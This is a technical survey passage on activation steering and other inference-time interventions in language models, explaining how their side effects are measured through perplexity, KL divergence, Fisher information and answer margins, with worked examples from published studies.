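# Measuring the side effects of inference-time representation interventions on language models

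## How interventions on internal representations work and what counts as a side effect

An inference-time representation intervention changes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, while the model is running. It leaves the weights unchanged. The most common kind, called activation steering, adds a vector to the activations at one layer to push the output in some direction, for example to make the model agree with the user more, refuse less often or talk more about weddings. Steering takes far less compute than retraining, and whoever applies it can adjust its strength or turn it off by changing one number.

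The activations that encode the tone of an answer also encode its facts, grammar and language, so an intervention aimed at one of these can change the others. Tests for such changes often disagree. For example, a model may keep its score on exam questions but write worse prose.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It turns each input token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them on. The first comes from an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In the notation of Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, with small simplifications, one layer does this:

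h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Here h is the activation at one token position. Every layer adds to h, and this running total is usually called the residual stream. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers, and its h consists of 4,096 numbers.

Norm is a rescaling step. In the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward components therefore depend on the direction of h and hardly at all on its length.

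After the last layer, the model normalises h once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

### Adding a vector

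The basic operation is one line long:

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v is a direction in activation space, and the strength α multiplies it. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Later layers take h' as their input, so the change reaches the logits by two routes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) separates them in its formula for the steered logits. The added αv persists to the end of the residual stream, and a remainder term collects all the changes it causes in the later layers' computations. The experimenter sets αv directly, but the remainder also depends on the text and the rest of the network.

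Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed v from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the prompts to the same number of tokens, ran both through the model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. Then they multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of a new prompt. In one example, they made the vector from a sentence about constantly discussing weddings and the negation of that sentence. When they added it to a neutral prompt about going up to a friend, the model continued it with an announcement about a wedding episode. They also tested how a wedding vector changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts existing text.

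A single pair is a noisy source, since anything else that differs between the two prompts ends up in the vector as well. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced, averages over many pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The sum runs over N pairs. The two members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, which matches the wanted behaviour in one and the opposite behaviour in the other. Panickssery and colleagues recorded h at that letter. At run time they added the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt. One of their vectors came from examples of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Added at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it produced warm approval of eating nothing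 but dessert at a strength of 2 and a warning about sugar and fat at a strength of −2.

Averaging removes accidental differences between the two groups of examples, but not systematic ones. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed their training data by drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. They then computed a direction from class means (here the target's mean minus the average of all the class means). Its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, so the topic direction accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Their remedy, which projects the vector away from variation that other classes share, kept 88% of its score on the same skewed data.

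Even with clean data, steering towards one value can also steer towards another. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering towards several values at once, starts from the observation that different values can produce similar vectors. When two vectors nearly coincide, adding one is nearly the same as adding the other.

### Other kinds of intervention

Some methods still add a vector but take it from a different source or add it at a different site. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Inference-Time Intervention as applying a mean difference between true and false examples inside selected attention heads, leaving the rest of the residual stream alone. Another source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions are called features,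 and many correspond to a recognisable topic or style. The experimenter can add a feature like any other steering vector or hold its coefficient at a chosen value.

Neuron amplification is a finer-grained intervention that changes the activations of individual neurons. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) define a neuron as a single output of the activation function in a feed-forward network. They looked for neurons that are active mainly on text in one language. For each one, they averaged its activation over each sentence in that language, took the highest average, and set the neuron to that value whenever the model ran.

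Unlike plain addition, rotation doesn't change the length of h. Vu and Nguyen rotate the activation through a chosen angle within a fixed two-dimensional plane, and they treat addition as a restricted case that can never turn it by a full 180 degrees. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) raises another objection to addition, which is that adding a fixed vector leaves different tokens with different amounts of the concept because their activations started from different places.

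The learned edits come closest to fine-tuning. LoReFT learns from examples how to change the activations within a small ("low-rank") subspace, and ReFT-r1 narrows that subspace to a single direction. Both methods keep the model's own weights frozen. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes LoReFT among the 23 methods and baselines it compares.

The strength settings of these methods have no common unit. An angle of 30 degrees can't be compared directly with a coefficient of 2, so a fair comparison has to use each method's intended effects and side effects.

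### Strength and relative strength

Even among methods that only add vectors, a strength of 2 can be a large or small change, because the length of v depends on the examples and the layer, and the length of h depends on the layer and the model. Vu and Nguyen found that activation lengths tend to grow with depth. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that they also grow with model size, but that researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw units. Adding a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 20 drastically but one of length 200 only slightly.

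The remedy is to report a ratio. Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

relative strength = ‖αv‖ / mean ‖h‖

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) calculates relative strength by dividing the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered model's activations. If the steering vector has length 10 and the coefficient is 1.5, the added vector has length 15. At a layer where activations have an average length of 50, the relative strength is 15/50 = 0.3. At a deeper layer where activations average 150, the same vector and coefficient give only 0.1, and reaching 0.3 would require a coefficient of 4.5.

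At a relative strength of 0.3, adding a vector v at a right angle to h turns the activation by about 17 degrees and lengthens it by about 4%, and the next normalisation step removes the lengthening. At a relative strength of 1, the turn is 45 degrees. As α grows further, the direction of v dominates the activation, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when the vector is added at every position, the logits eventually stop depending on the prompt.

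Steering vectors computed from data tend to be short relative to the activations they modify. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that takes both images and text, the activations at layers 22 to 24 had average lengths of roughly 244 to 391, while the mean-difference vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. Adding such a vector once, with a coefficient of 1, gives a relative strength of about one seventh. A vector as long as the activation would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and *FearCaut-Qwen* rejected that scale because it would have pushed the model into degenerate text.

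Some researchers set the ratio token by token. Xenos and colleagues multiply a vector of length 1 by a chosen fraction of each token's activation length, so tokens with longer activations get a larger push. Under Raj's definition, every token gets the same push, and a ratio of 0.3 describes only the average token. Two studies that both report 0.3 may therefore have applied slightly different interventions.

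An equal ratio of push to activation length doesn't guarantee an equal effect either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its coefficients by the activation length at each layer, which in a 2-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Steering at layer 24 made the text incoherent, which the paper attributes to a push about 2.5 times as strong. But the push was the same fraction of the activation length at both layers. Relative strength is still useful for comparing the size of interventions, but the same relative strength can disrupt the text more at one layer than at another.

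### Target effects and side effects

The target effect is the change the experimenter meant to produce. A side effect is any other change in the model's performance or behaviour. Both are changes relative to the unsteered model, which is the same model run with the same prompts and decoding settings but without the intervention.

Whether a change counts as an intended effect or a side effect depends on the experimenter's purpose, so the same test can measure either. For example, Xenos and colleagues steer models towards truthfulness and count a higher score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, as success. Yang and colleagues steer models towards 500 assorted concepts and count a change in that score as a side effect.

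Under this definition, a side effect can be an improvement as well as a harm. Yang and colleagues account for both by orienting every measure so that higher is better, then subtracting the steered score from the unsteered one. A fall from 62 to 60 counts as +2, a degradation, and a rise from 62 to 63 counts as −1, an improvement.

Side effects can be improvements. Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified language neurons to shift a model's answers into a given language, which was the target effect. When the amplified neurons belonged to the language of the test, average accuracy on a factual-knowledge benchmark rose by 0.16 to 1.02 points in all six models, and for some languages the model also predicted text better. Amplifying neurons for a different language lowered accuracy on a commonsense-reasoning test by 3.4 to 7.2 points on average, so a single average over all these conditions would hide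 the gains.

### Three ways of testing a model

A researcher can use the model to score a fixed text, have it choose among given answers, or let it write freely. These procedures test different parts of the model's probability distribution, and each has its own measures.

Scoring a fixed text means running the model over a passage that somebody has already written and recording the probability it gives to each actual next token. The average of minus the logarithm of these probabilities is the negative log-likelihood, often shortened to NLL:

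NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens scored. A lower NLL is better, and perplexity is its exponential, exp(NLL). For example, if the model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. The average is 1.386, so the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens.

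If steering halves the last probability to 1/16, the negative log-likelihood rises by 0.231 and perplexity rises from 4 to about 5.04, a ratio of 1.26. Raj reports both the difference and the ratio, based on 32,768 predictions per model on passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. He compares each steered model only with its own unsteered version. Models split text into tokens differently, so their raw perplexities are not directly comparable.

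Perplexity registers only the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution before and after:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)]

Here p is the unsteered model's distribution, q is the steered model's, and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they improved. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and steering swaps the first two. The KL divergence is 0.173 whichever token comes next, even though steering made the prediction better if that token is the second and worse if it is the first.

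When the model has to choose among given answers, most of the distribution drops out. Only the scores of the listed options count, and for accuracy only which of them is highest. The margin keeps more of the information:

margin = score of the correct answer − score of its strongest rival

The scores may be logits or log probabilities, and a positive margin means a correct choice. If steering cuts a margin from 0.8 to 0.1, accuracy on that question does not change, although slightly stronger steering might flip the answer. With two options and logits as scores, the margin also determines the probability of the correct option relative to the other, which here falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Raj uses this two-way probability to measure his target behaviours and plain accuracy to measure lost capability. Where the options are whole sentences of unequal length, he compares their average log-likelihood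 per token, because a longer sentence would otherwise score lower just for being long.

When a steered model generates text freely, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so one odd word can lead to another. This does not happen when the model is tested on a fixed text, because the test supplies the real next token after each prediction. Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of open-ended answers fall at larger steering strengths, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers, and limited the strengths they used for that reason.

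Free text seldom has one right answer to check against, but some tests provide one. In GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model writes out a solution and the tester checks the final number. Otherwise, the score usually comes from an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the text against a written rubric. On one of their benchmarks, Xenos and colleagues use three separate calls to ask the judge whether the concept is present, whether the response is relevant to the instruction and whether the prose is fluent, so that a strong display of the concept cannot raise the fluency score. They also generate every steered and unsteered text by always taking the most likely next token, so that random sampling doesn't affect the comparison.

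## What theory predicts about losses on different tasks

Steering changes the logits, and each kind of test depends on a different feature of that change. A likelihood test depends on how much probability the actual next token gains or loses, a multiple-choice test on whether two options swap rank, and a writing test on the effect over hundreds of tokens. Simple algebra can explain why a model steered with the same vector can do well on one test and badly on another.

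### The loss after a small shift

In terms of the logits z, the negative log-likelihood of the actual next token y, or loss for short, is

loss = log Σ exp(zᵢ) − z_y

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A small step along the steering vector changes every logit. If sᵢ is the rate at which token i's logit rises with the strength, then a strength of α adds about αsᵢ to it. Expanding the loss to second order gives

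change in loss ≈ α(s̄ − s_y) + ½α² Var(s)

Here s̄ is the average of the rates and Var(s) is their variance, both weighted by the unsteered model's probabilities. The linear term is negative, so the prediction improves, when steering raises the actual token's logit by more than the average. The quadratic term is never negative. (The later layers don't respond in exact proportion to α, which adds another quadratic term of either sign.)

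Now average over a text in which token i comes next with frequency qᵢ, while the model expects it with probability pᵢ:

average change ≈ α Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)sᵢ + ½α² Var(s)

If the text comes from the model's own distribution, q equals p and the linear term vanishes. So does the extra term from the later layers. The expected rise in loss is then Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/pᵢ′), where p′ is the steered distribution, and this is exactly the KL divergence from the unsteered model to the steered one. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, no steering vector of any strength can lower the average loss on text sampled from the unsteered model. For small α,

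KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the next-token distribution is to a change of h in each direction. For small α, the loss grows with α², so doubling α quadruples the loss.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, prove that vᵀFv equals the variance of the logit shifts when the vector is added just before the final matrix. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance and causes no loss, because the softmax output stays the same. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) derives the same quadratic formula for the loss from small changes to a model's weights.

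Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.5, and steering raises only that token's logit, by α. The variance is 0.25, so at α = 0.2 the formula gives a loss increase of ½ × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.005 on the model's own text, close to the exact value of 0.00499. If the token makes up 60% of the next tokens in some other text, the linear term is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.02, and the loss falls by 0.015. The reduction peaks at about 0.02 near α = 0.4, which lowers perplexity by 2%, and disappears by about α = 0.8. If the token makes up only 40% of the text, steering at α = 0.2 raises the loss by 0.025.

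So perplexity can fall when steering corrects a mismatch between the model and the text, which may explain the gains that Rahmanisa and colleagues saw in some languages. Whenever the linear term isn't zero, either v or −v lowers the loss at a small enough strength.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. But their proof is for a simplified model that has learned its training probabilities perfectly, with the loss measured on that same training data. They show that the loss then has no linear term in α and that its quadratic coefficient is a variance. The linear term has to vanish because this is the case q = p.

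Beyond the proof, they also measured the loss of eleven models on a million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. In all eleven, the loss traced a U around α = 0, then levelled off at large strengths. A linear term should be small on FineWeb because the text is broad and resembles what models train on. It could be larger on a narrow collection, such as legal contracts or one person's letters. A curve can also look like a U around zero when its lowest point is slightly to one side, as in the example above, where it is at α = 0.4.

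### Why vectors of equal length have different costs

The formula ½α²vᵀFv depends on the direction of v as well as its length. Relative strength captures only the length.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the direction matters. The Fisher matrix is easiest to compute at the last layer, but experimenters usually steer earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the last-layer matrix H into the matrix for an earlier layer, JᵀHJ. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast the final activation changes with the earlier one.

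In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, this matrix was very uneven. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter to the output, was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In two 8-billion-parameter models with 4,096-dimensional activations, it was between 3 and 6, but it was computed only within the 50 or so most influential directions. Two vectors of the same relative strength can therefore have very different effects on the output. This may explain the difference between layers in *Look Before You Steer*.

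The quadratic formula predicts the actual loss less reliably. Wang and colleagues can guarantee its accuracy only within a small radius of the original activation. In their tests on a synthetic softmax model, the median step was between 82 and 1,183 times that radius. The formula's direction was still nearly optimal, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 to the exact optimal direction, but the guarantee no longer covered its KL values.

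### Euclidean and dual steering

If changes in some directions disturb a model's output more than others, an experimenter can look for the change that achieves a given target effect with the least disturbance. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, solve this problem at the last layer. They start from a linear probe β, a vector whose dot product with the activation shows how strongly a concept is present. Euclidean steering, the usual method, adds β to the activation. This reaches a given probe score with the smallest change to the activation, but not necessarily the smallest change to the output.

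Dual steering takes its steps in a different set of coordinates. Each token has an output vector, its row in the model's final matrix. The dual coordinate φ of an activation is the average of these output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives the tokens. Dual steering adds β to φ and then finds the activation that produces the new average. For a small step Δ in the activation, this means solving

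FΔ = εβ

where ε sets the size of the step. The solution moves less in directions where F is large and more where F is small.

In a two-dimensional example, let β = (1, 1) and let F be diagonal with entries 4 and 1. To raise the probe score by 1, Euclidean steering moves the activation by δ = (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty ½δᵀFδ is ½(4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25) = 0.625. Dual steering raises the score by the same amount with δ = (0.2, 0.8), and the penalty is 0.4.

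Park and colleagues prove that dual steering is optimal in this sense at any step size. They minimize the KL divergence from the original distribution over all activations with the chosen probe score. The gradient of that divergence is the new φ minus the old one. At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every change that keeps the score fixed, so it must point along β.

That result concerns the whole distribution, including the part the experimenter meant to change. Park and colleagues need a stronger assumption to extend it to side effects. If a vector changes male words into female ones, then after the prompt "He is my", probability should ideally move from "father" to "mother" while "friend" keeps its share. If the distribution factorises into a male-or-female part and a part for everything else, setting the probe score determines the first part, so the smallest total change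 is also the smallest off-target change. Factorising requires the odds of "mother" against "father" to equal the odds of "aunt" against "uncle", and likewise for every other pair. The probe must also give the right probability for the concept everywhere, not only near its training examples. Park and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions can fail in practice.

They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, with three changes of verb form and a change from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. Their off-target KL compares the distributions after merging each pair, such as "father" and "mother", into one item, so moving probability within a pair doesn't count. In the example they plot, a sentence ends with "to build and", and the target is the third-person form of the next verb. Euclidean steering shifted some probability to the unrelated word "to" along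 the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". For English to French and for two image concepts, Euclidean steering's off-target KL rose as the target probability approached 1, while dual steering's stayed lower.

The advantage did not always hold. When the probe was a difference between average activations, as most steering vectors are, Euclidean steering also kept the off-target KL low for several concepts, though it could still change the ranking of the off-target words.

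Wang and colleagues applied the idea to inner layers and compared the resulting method, FishBack, with existing methods on three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". They steered each context until the target form had a set share of the probability, from 0.3 to 0.9, then measured the off-target KL on all tokens outside the verb pairs. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to FishBack's, so a value above 1 means FishBack disturbed the other tokens less. It covers four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers tested in the two larger models. Representation Surgery steers with a fitted affine map, and the last row is FishBack without the Fisher correction.

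| Method compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation addition from a single pair | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT-r1 | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack without the Fisher correction | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

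The last row is the best test of the theory, because the two procedures differ only in the correction. The results in the other rows also reflect FishBack's use of a new direction for every context, where most of the other methods use a fixed one. Even so, contrastive activation addition had lower off-target KL than FishBack in nearly a third of the GPT-2 cases. The medians exclude every case in which either method missed the target, and at layer 3 of GPT-2 the single-pair method reached only 13% of its targets.

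At layers about three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage almost disappeared, and only 3 of 36 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Wang and colleagues had expected a smaller gain at these layers because the Fisher matrix is less uneven there.

Both studies selected positions where the model's three most likely next tokens all belonged to the word pairs in question. They measured next-token probabilities, so it is still unknown whether a lower off-target KL also protects exam scores or essay quality.

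### Why choosing among answers can be robust

A multiple-choice score can stay the same while the likelihood gets much worse. Suppose the four answer letters have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the first is correct, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Steering then lowers the logits of all four letters by 3 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The letters keep their order, so accuracy doesn't change, and the correct one still has two thirds of the probability that the four share. But its actual probability drops from 0.60 to 0.21, and the negative log-likelihood rises by 1.07. Other tokens now have 69% of the probability, so if the model wrote freely, it would probably not begin with one of the four letters.

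Steering flips a correct answer only when it raises the strongest rival's logit relative to the correct option's by more than the margin, which is the gap between the two before steering. Suppose the margin is 0.8 and the rival gains 0.3 per unit of steering strength α. The score doesn't change until α reaches about 2.7, but the likelihood changes from the start. If steering moves no option's logit by more than d, no answer with a margin above 2d can flip.

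Accuracy therefore depends on how many questions have small margins. A disturbance that changes accuracy on a benchmark with many small margins may go undetected on one where the model is usually confident. Flips in opposite directions also cancel out. If steering changes five answers out of a hundred from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, accuracy falls by two points although eight answers changed.

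Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, tried to predict the target effect and the loss together. They proved a lower bound on the target behaviour that rises roughly in proportion to steering strength before levelling off, and an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer that falls with the square of the strength when the strength is near zero. If the actual effects follow these shapes, weak steering offers a favourable tradeoff because the benefit grows faster than the loss at first.

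The second bound assumes that steering adds random noise to the logits of the most likely answers. That is plausible when the vector is unrelated to the questions, but less so when a truthfulness vector is used on a test of factual knowledge. The bound is also loose. At zero strength it lies above the model's actual performance, so it doesn't prove that weak steering harms performance. With values in the range Wolf and colleagues report, it drops below the unsteered probability only when the steering coefficient reaches about 3.

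Their measurements followed the predicted shapes, but the theory was less accurate about the size of the trade-off. They steered two versions of Llama 2 13B towards or away from harmful and racist answers, and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the target behaviour, with a modest loss on MMLU. Fitting the predicted curves to the data gave constants of 0.5 to 3 for the target effect and 0.33 to 0.66 for the loss. Estimating the same constants directly from the model's activations and logits gave 0.1 to 0.4 for both.

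The main MMLU test measured the probability of the correct answer relative to the letters A to D only, so probability leaking to other tokens could not affect the result. Losses were similar when the model wrote full answers, which suggests that leakage was not a large problem at these strengths. Performance on a coding test, where answers run to many tokens, also peaked near zero strength.

### Why long outputs can be fragile

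Small risks add up over a long answer. Suppose steering creates a 0.5% chance at each token that the text goes wrong, for example by switching language or starting to repeat itself. A one-token answer has a 99.5% chance of avoiding such an error. If the errors are independent, that chance falls to 90% for a 20-token answer and 37% for a 200-token answer (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A multiple-choice test could miss almost all of this risk because its answers are so short.

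The error rate in this example is illustrative, and the assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. Errors may be concentrated in certain prompts. If half the prompts have no risk of error and the other half have a 1% risk per token, the average risk is still 0.5% per token, but 57% of the 200-token answers contain no errors. Models can also recover from an odd word. But one error can lead to more when the model writes freely, so a rate measured on human-written text would then be too low.

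The argument can also be made with KL divergence, without assuming independence. Entesari and colleagues explain that the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, taken over text written by the steered model. (They measure from the steered model to the unsteered one, which for small shifts gives nearly the same value as the reverse.) At 0.005 per token, the value in the first example above, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 1.

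Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the change in the probability of any event to the square root of half the divergence. The limit is 5 percentage points for a single token with a divergence of 0.005, and 71 points for the 200-token answer. The actual change may be far smaller, since much of the divergence may come from harmless differences in wording. But a small divergence per token does not guarantee that a long answer stays correct.

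The Fisher formula is also less certain to be accurate for long answers, because steering changes the earlier words, which then change the distribution of the later ones. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient of the divergence is small when steering is weak and the answer's length is fixed, but their bound on this error grows as shifts accumulate at more positions.

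They still found the formula useful in practice. Their method tunes a separate vector for each position in the answer to maximise a reward, with a penalty based on vᵀFv. Across four models and two tasks, human preferences and writing code, it reached the highest average reward in six of seven settings. Its answers were about as coherent and varied as those chosen by sampling many unsteered answers and keeping the best.

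## Perplexity and divergence on fixed text

Testing a steered model on fixed text takes little compute and needs no judge or answer key. But readers need to know which text the models scored to interpret a perplexity figure. Some published figures come from a different test, in which a second model scores the steered model's output.

### Running the comparison

The experimenter chooses a corpus, cuts it into passages and turns each passage into tokens once. The steered and unsteered models then process exactly the same tokens, and the experimenter records each model's loss at every position. Both need the same numerical precision, because compressing a model's weights changes its perplexity even without steering. The average difference over T tokens is

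Δ = (1/T) Σ (steered loss − unsteered loss)

and exp(Δ) is the ratio of the two perplexities. A ratio of 1.03 means that steering raised perplexity by 3%.

Working with per-document differences makes the test more precise. Suppose 200 documents of equal length give an average difference of 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between documents. The standard error is 0.10/√200 = 0.007, so the 95% interval for the perplexity ratio runs from about 1.016 to 1.045. The losses vary much more than the differences because some documents are harder to predict. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two models score separate sets of 200 documents, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, and an effect of 0.03 can't be distinguished from noise.

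The interval has to treat the document as the unit because neighbouring tokens are not independent. One way to calculate it is to draw documents with replacement, recalculate Δ, and repeat this a few thousand times. Pletenev (2026) resampled whole prompts this way to compare detection scores in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, a study of whether steering can watermark text. When combining several vectors or runs, it is safer to average the values of Δ than the ratios. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 cancel out, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25.

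### How the set-up changes the result

The choice of corpus can reverse the result. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which a vector made from the word "worst" lowered GPT-2's perplexity on negative Yelp reviews and raised it on positive ones. The average change over both kinds of review could have been near zero.

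Cleaning the corpus can also remove a side effect from the measurement. Turner and colleagues noticed that their steered models got worse at predicting null characters, invisible characters sometimes found in scraped text, and could not explain why. They removed sequences of null characters from their corpus before testing. That is reasonable if nobody cares about null characters, but the resulting ratio leaves out one effect of steering.

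Chat models learn to reply inside a template with special markers around the user's message and the answer, which ordinary web text lacks. Hao and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to test a chat model on pretraining-style text, and they score answers to questions instead. Such a test should count only the answer's tokens, since the model doesn't have to write the question.

The result also depends on where the experimenter adds the vector. Turner and colleagues added theirs at the beginning of the text and left the predictions at those positions out of the score, so the vector could affect the scored predictions only through attention. Most later methods add the vector at every position, or every position after the prompt, so it changes each scored prediction directly. A coefficient of 1 is a much milder intervention in the first case than in the second.

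The measured effect also depends on context length. A vector added only at the start probably has less influence as the text goes on, so a ratio measured on single sentences may overstate the effect on a long article. If the vector is added everywhere, the disturbance may grow with context length because later tokens draw on more altered activations. Short passages also have higher perplexity even without the vector, because the model has little context for the first few words. Both models must therefore score the same passages, cut at the same points.

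### Wedding sentences, model answers and web text

A 2023 experiment by Turner and colleagues shows how much the measured effect can depend on the text. They subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a blank prompt from its activations for the word "weddings", then added the difference at layer 16 of the model (1.5 billion parameters) with a coefficient of 1. They drew 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Half contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". They split the documents into sentences and scored each one with and without the added difference.

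On wedding-related sentences the perplexity ratio was 0.875, a drop in loss of 0.134 per token. On unrelated sentences it was 0.994, so the model predicted them about as well as before. For comparison, running the unsteered model with the word "weddings" in front of each sentence gave almost the same benefit on wedding sentences, with a ratio of 0.890, but raised perplexity by 13% on the others. A single added word is a crude prompt, so this comparison is weak evidence of how a well-written prompt would perform. The main pattern also appeared in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

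The probabilities of individual tokens can change even when the ratio is close to 1. In a separate sample of 500 documents, Turner and colleagues averaged the change in log probability for each token that appeared more than 20 times. The probability of "bride" rose about fivefold, as hoped. But "OG" and "08" also became at least twice as likely, for no obvious reason, and the probability of "Image" fell by about 30%.

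Hao and colleagues obtained a much less encouraging result two years later. They steered Llama 3 8B, a chat model, towards traits such as extraversion, honesty and power-seeking, using contrastive vectors at a strength of 1. They collected the unsteered model's answers to questions about each trait and measured how well the steered model predicted those answers. On yes/no questions from a published collection, perplexity worsened on almost all topics. On open questions written by another language model, DeepSeek R1, they detected no improvement from any vector.

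Hao and colleagues conclude that steering vectors generally harm performance, but this is too strong a conclusion to draw from the text they chose. If the answers are random samples from the unsteered model, no steering vector can lower the expected loss on them, so even one that made every answer wiser would score badly. If the model instead always chose its most likely token, a vector could in principle lower the loss, but the unsteered model would already give most of those tokens a high probability. They describe their measure as an approximation to the KL divergence, so it shows that the steered model would have answered differently, which is the purpose of steering.

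In a preliminary experiment, they also steered Gemma 2 2B with a sparse-autoencoder feature related to French and measured how the loss changed on individual texts from a random part of the Pile, a large and varied training corpus. Loss fell most on a French text about spelling and rose most on a Dutch text about a footballer. This suggests that the steering favoured French partly at the expense of other languages, an effect that would hardly show in a single average over a mostly English corpus.

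Unlike the previous two experiments, *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the loss grows with strength, using the first 100 records of OpenWebText. The researchers scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength from 0 to 300, and added it at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared four ways of making a vector, including contrastive activation addition and their own method, which combines several sparse-autoencoder features. They averaged the results over nine targets, such as anger, praise and weddings.

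For all four methods, perplexity began to rise more steeply at a strength of about 40. Below that, three of the methods kept perplexity close to that of the unsteered model, while adding a single sparse-autoencoder feature raised it more. Soo and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the results above 150, where every method produced incoherent text.

They suggest that 40 may be a universal threshold, but the evidence comes from one layer of one small model. The average over nine targets could also hide a vector that fails at 20 or one that still works at 60. The bend in the curve also did not mark the best setting for use. When they steered the same model towards expressions of love, the combined score for effect and coherence was highest at a strength of 80, twice the supposed threshold.

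That 40 isn't comparable with the 1 used in the other two experiments, because Soo and colleagues multiplied vectors of length 1, while the others multiplied raw differences between activations. The model matters just as much. According to Pletenev, activations have a typical length of about 100 at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B and about 2,200 at layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B, so adding a vector of length 40 would give a relative strength of 0.4 in the first and 0.02 in the second. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), the search for a good coefficient on one task covered 5 to 40 for Llama-3-8B and 200 to 800 for Qwen-2-7B.

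### Scoring generated text with a second model

Many papers instead have the steered model write a text, then report the perplexity of that text under another model or the unsteered version of the same model. This measures how predictable the steered model's writing is to the scoring model, not how well the steered model predicts text.

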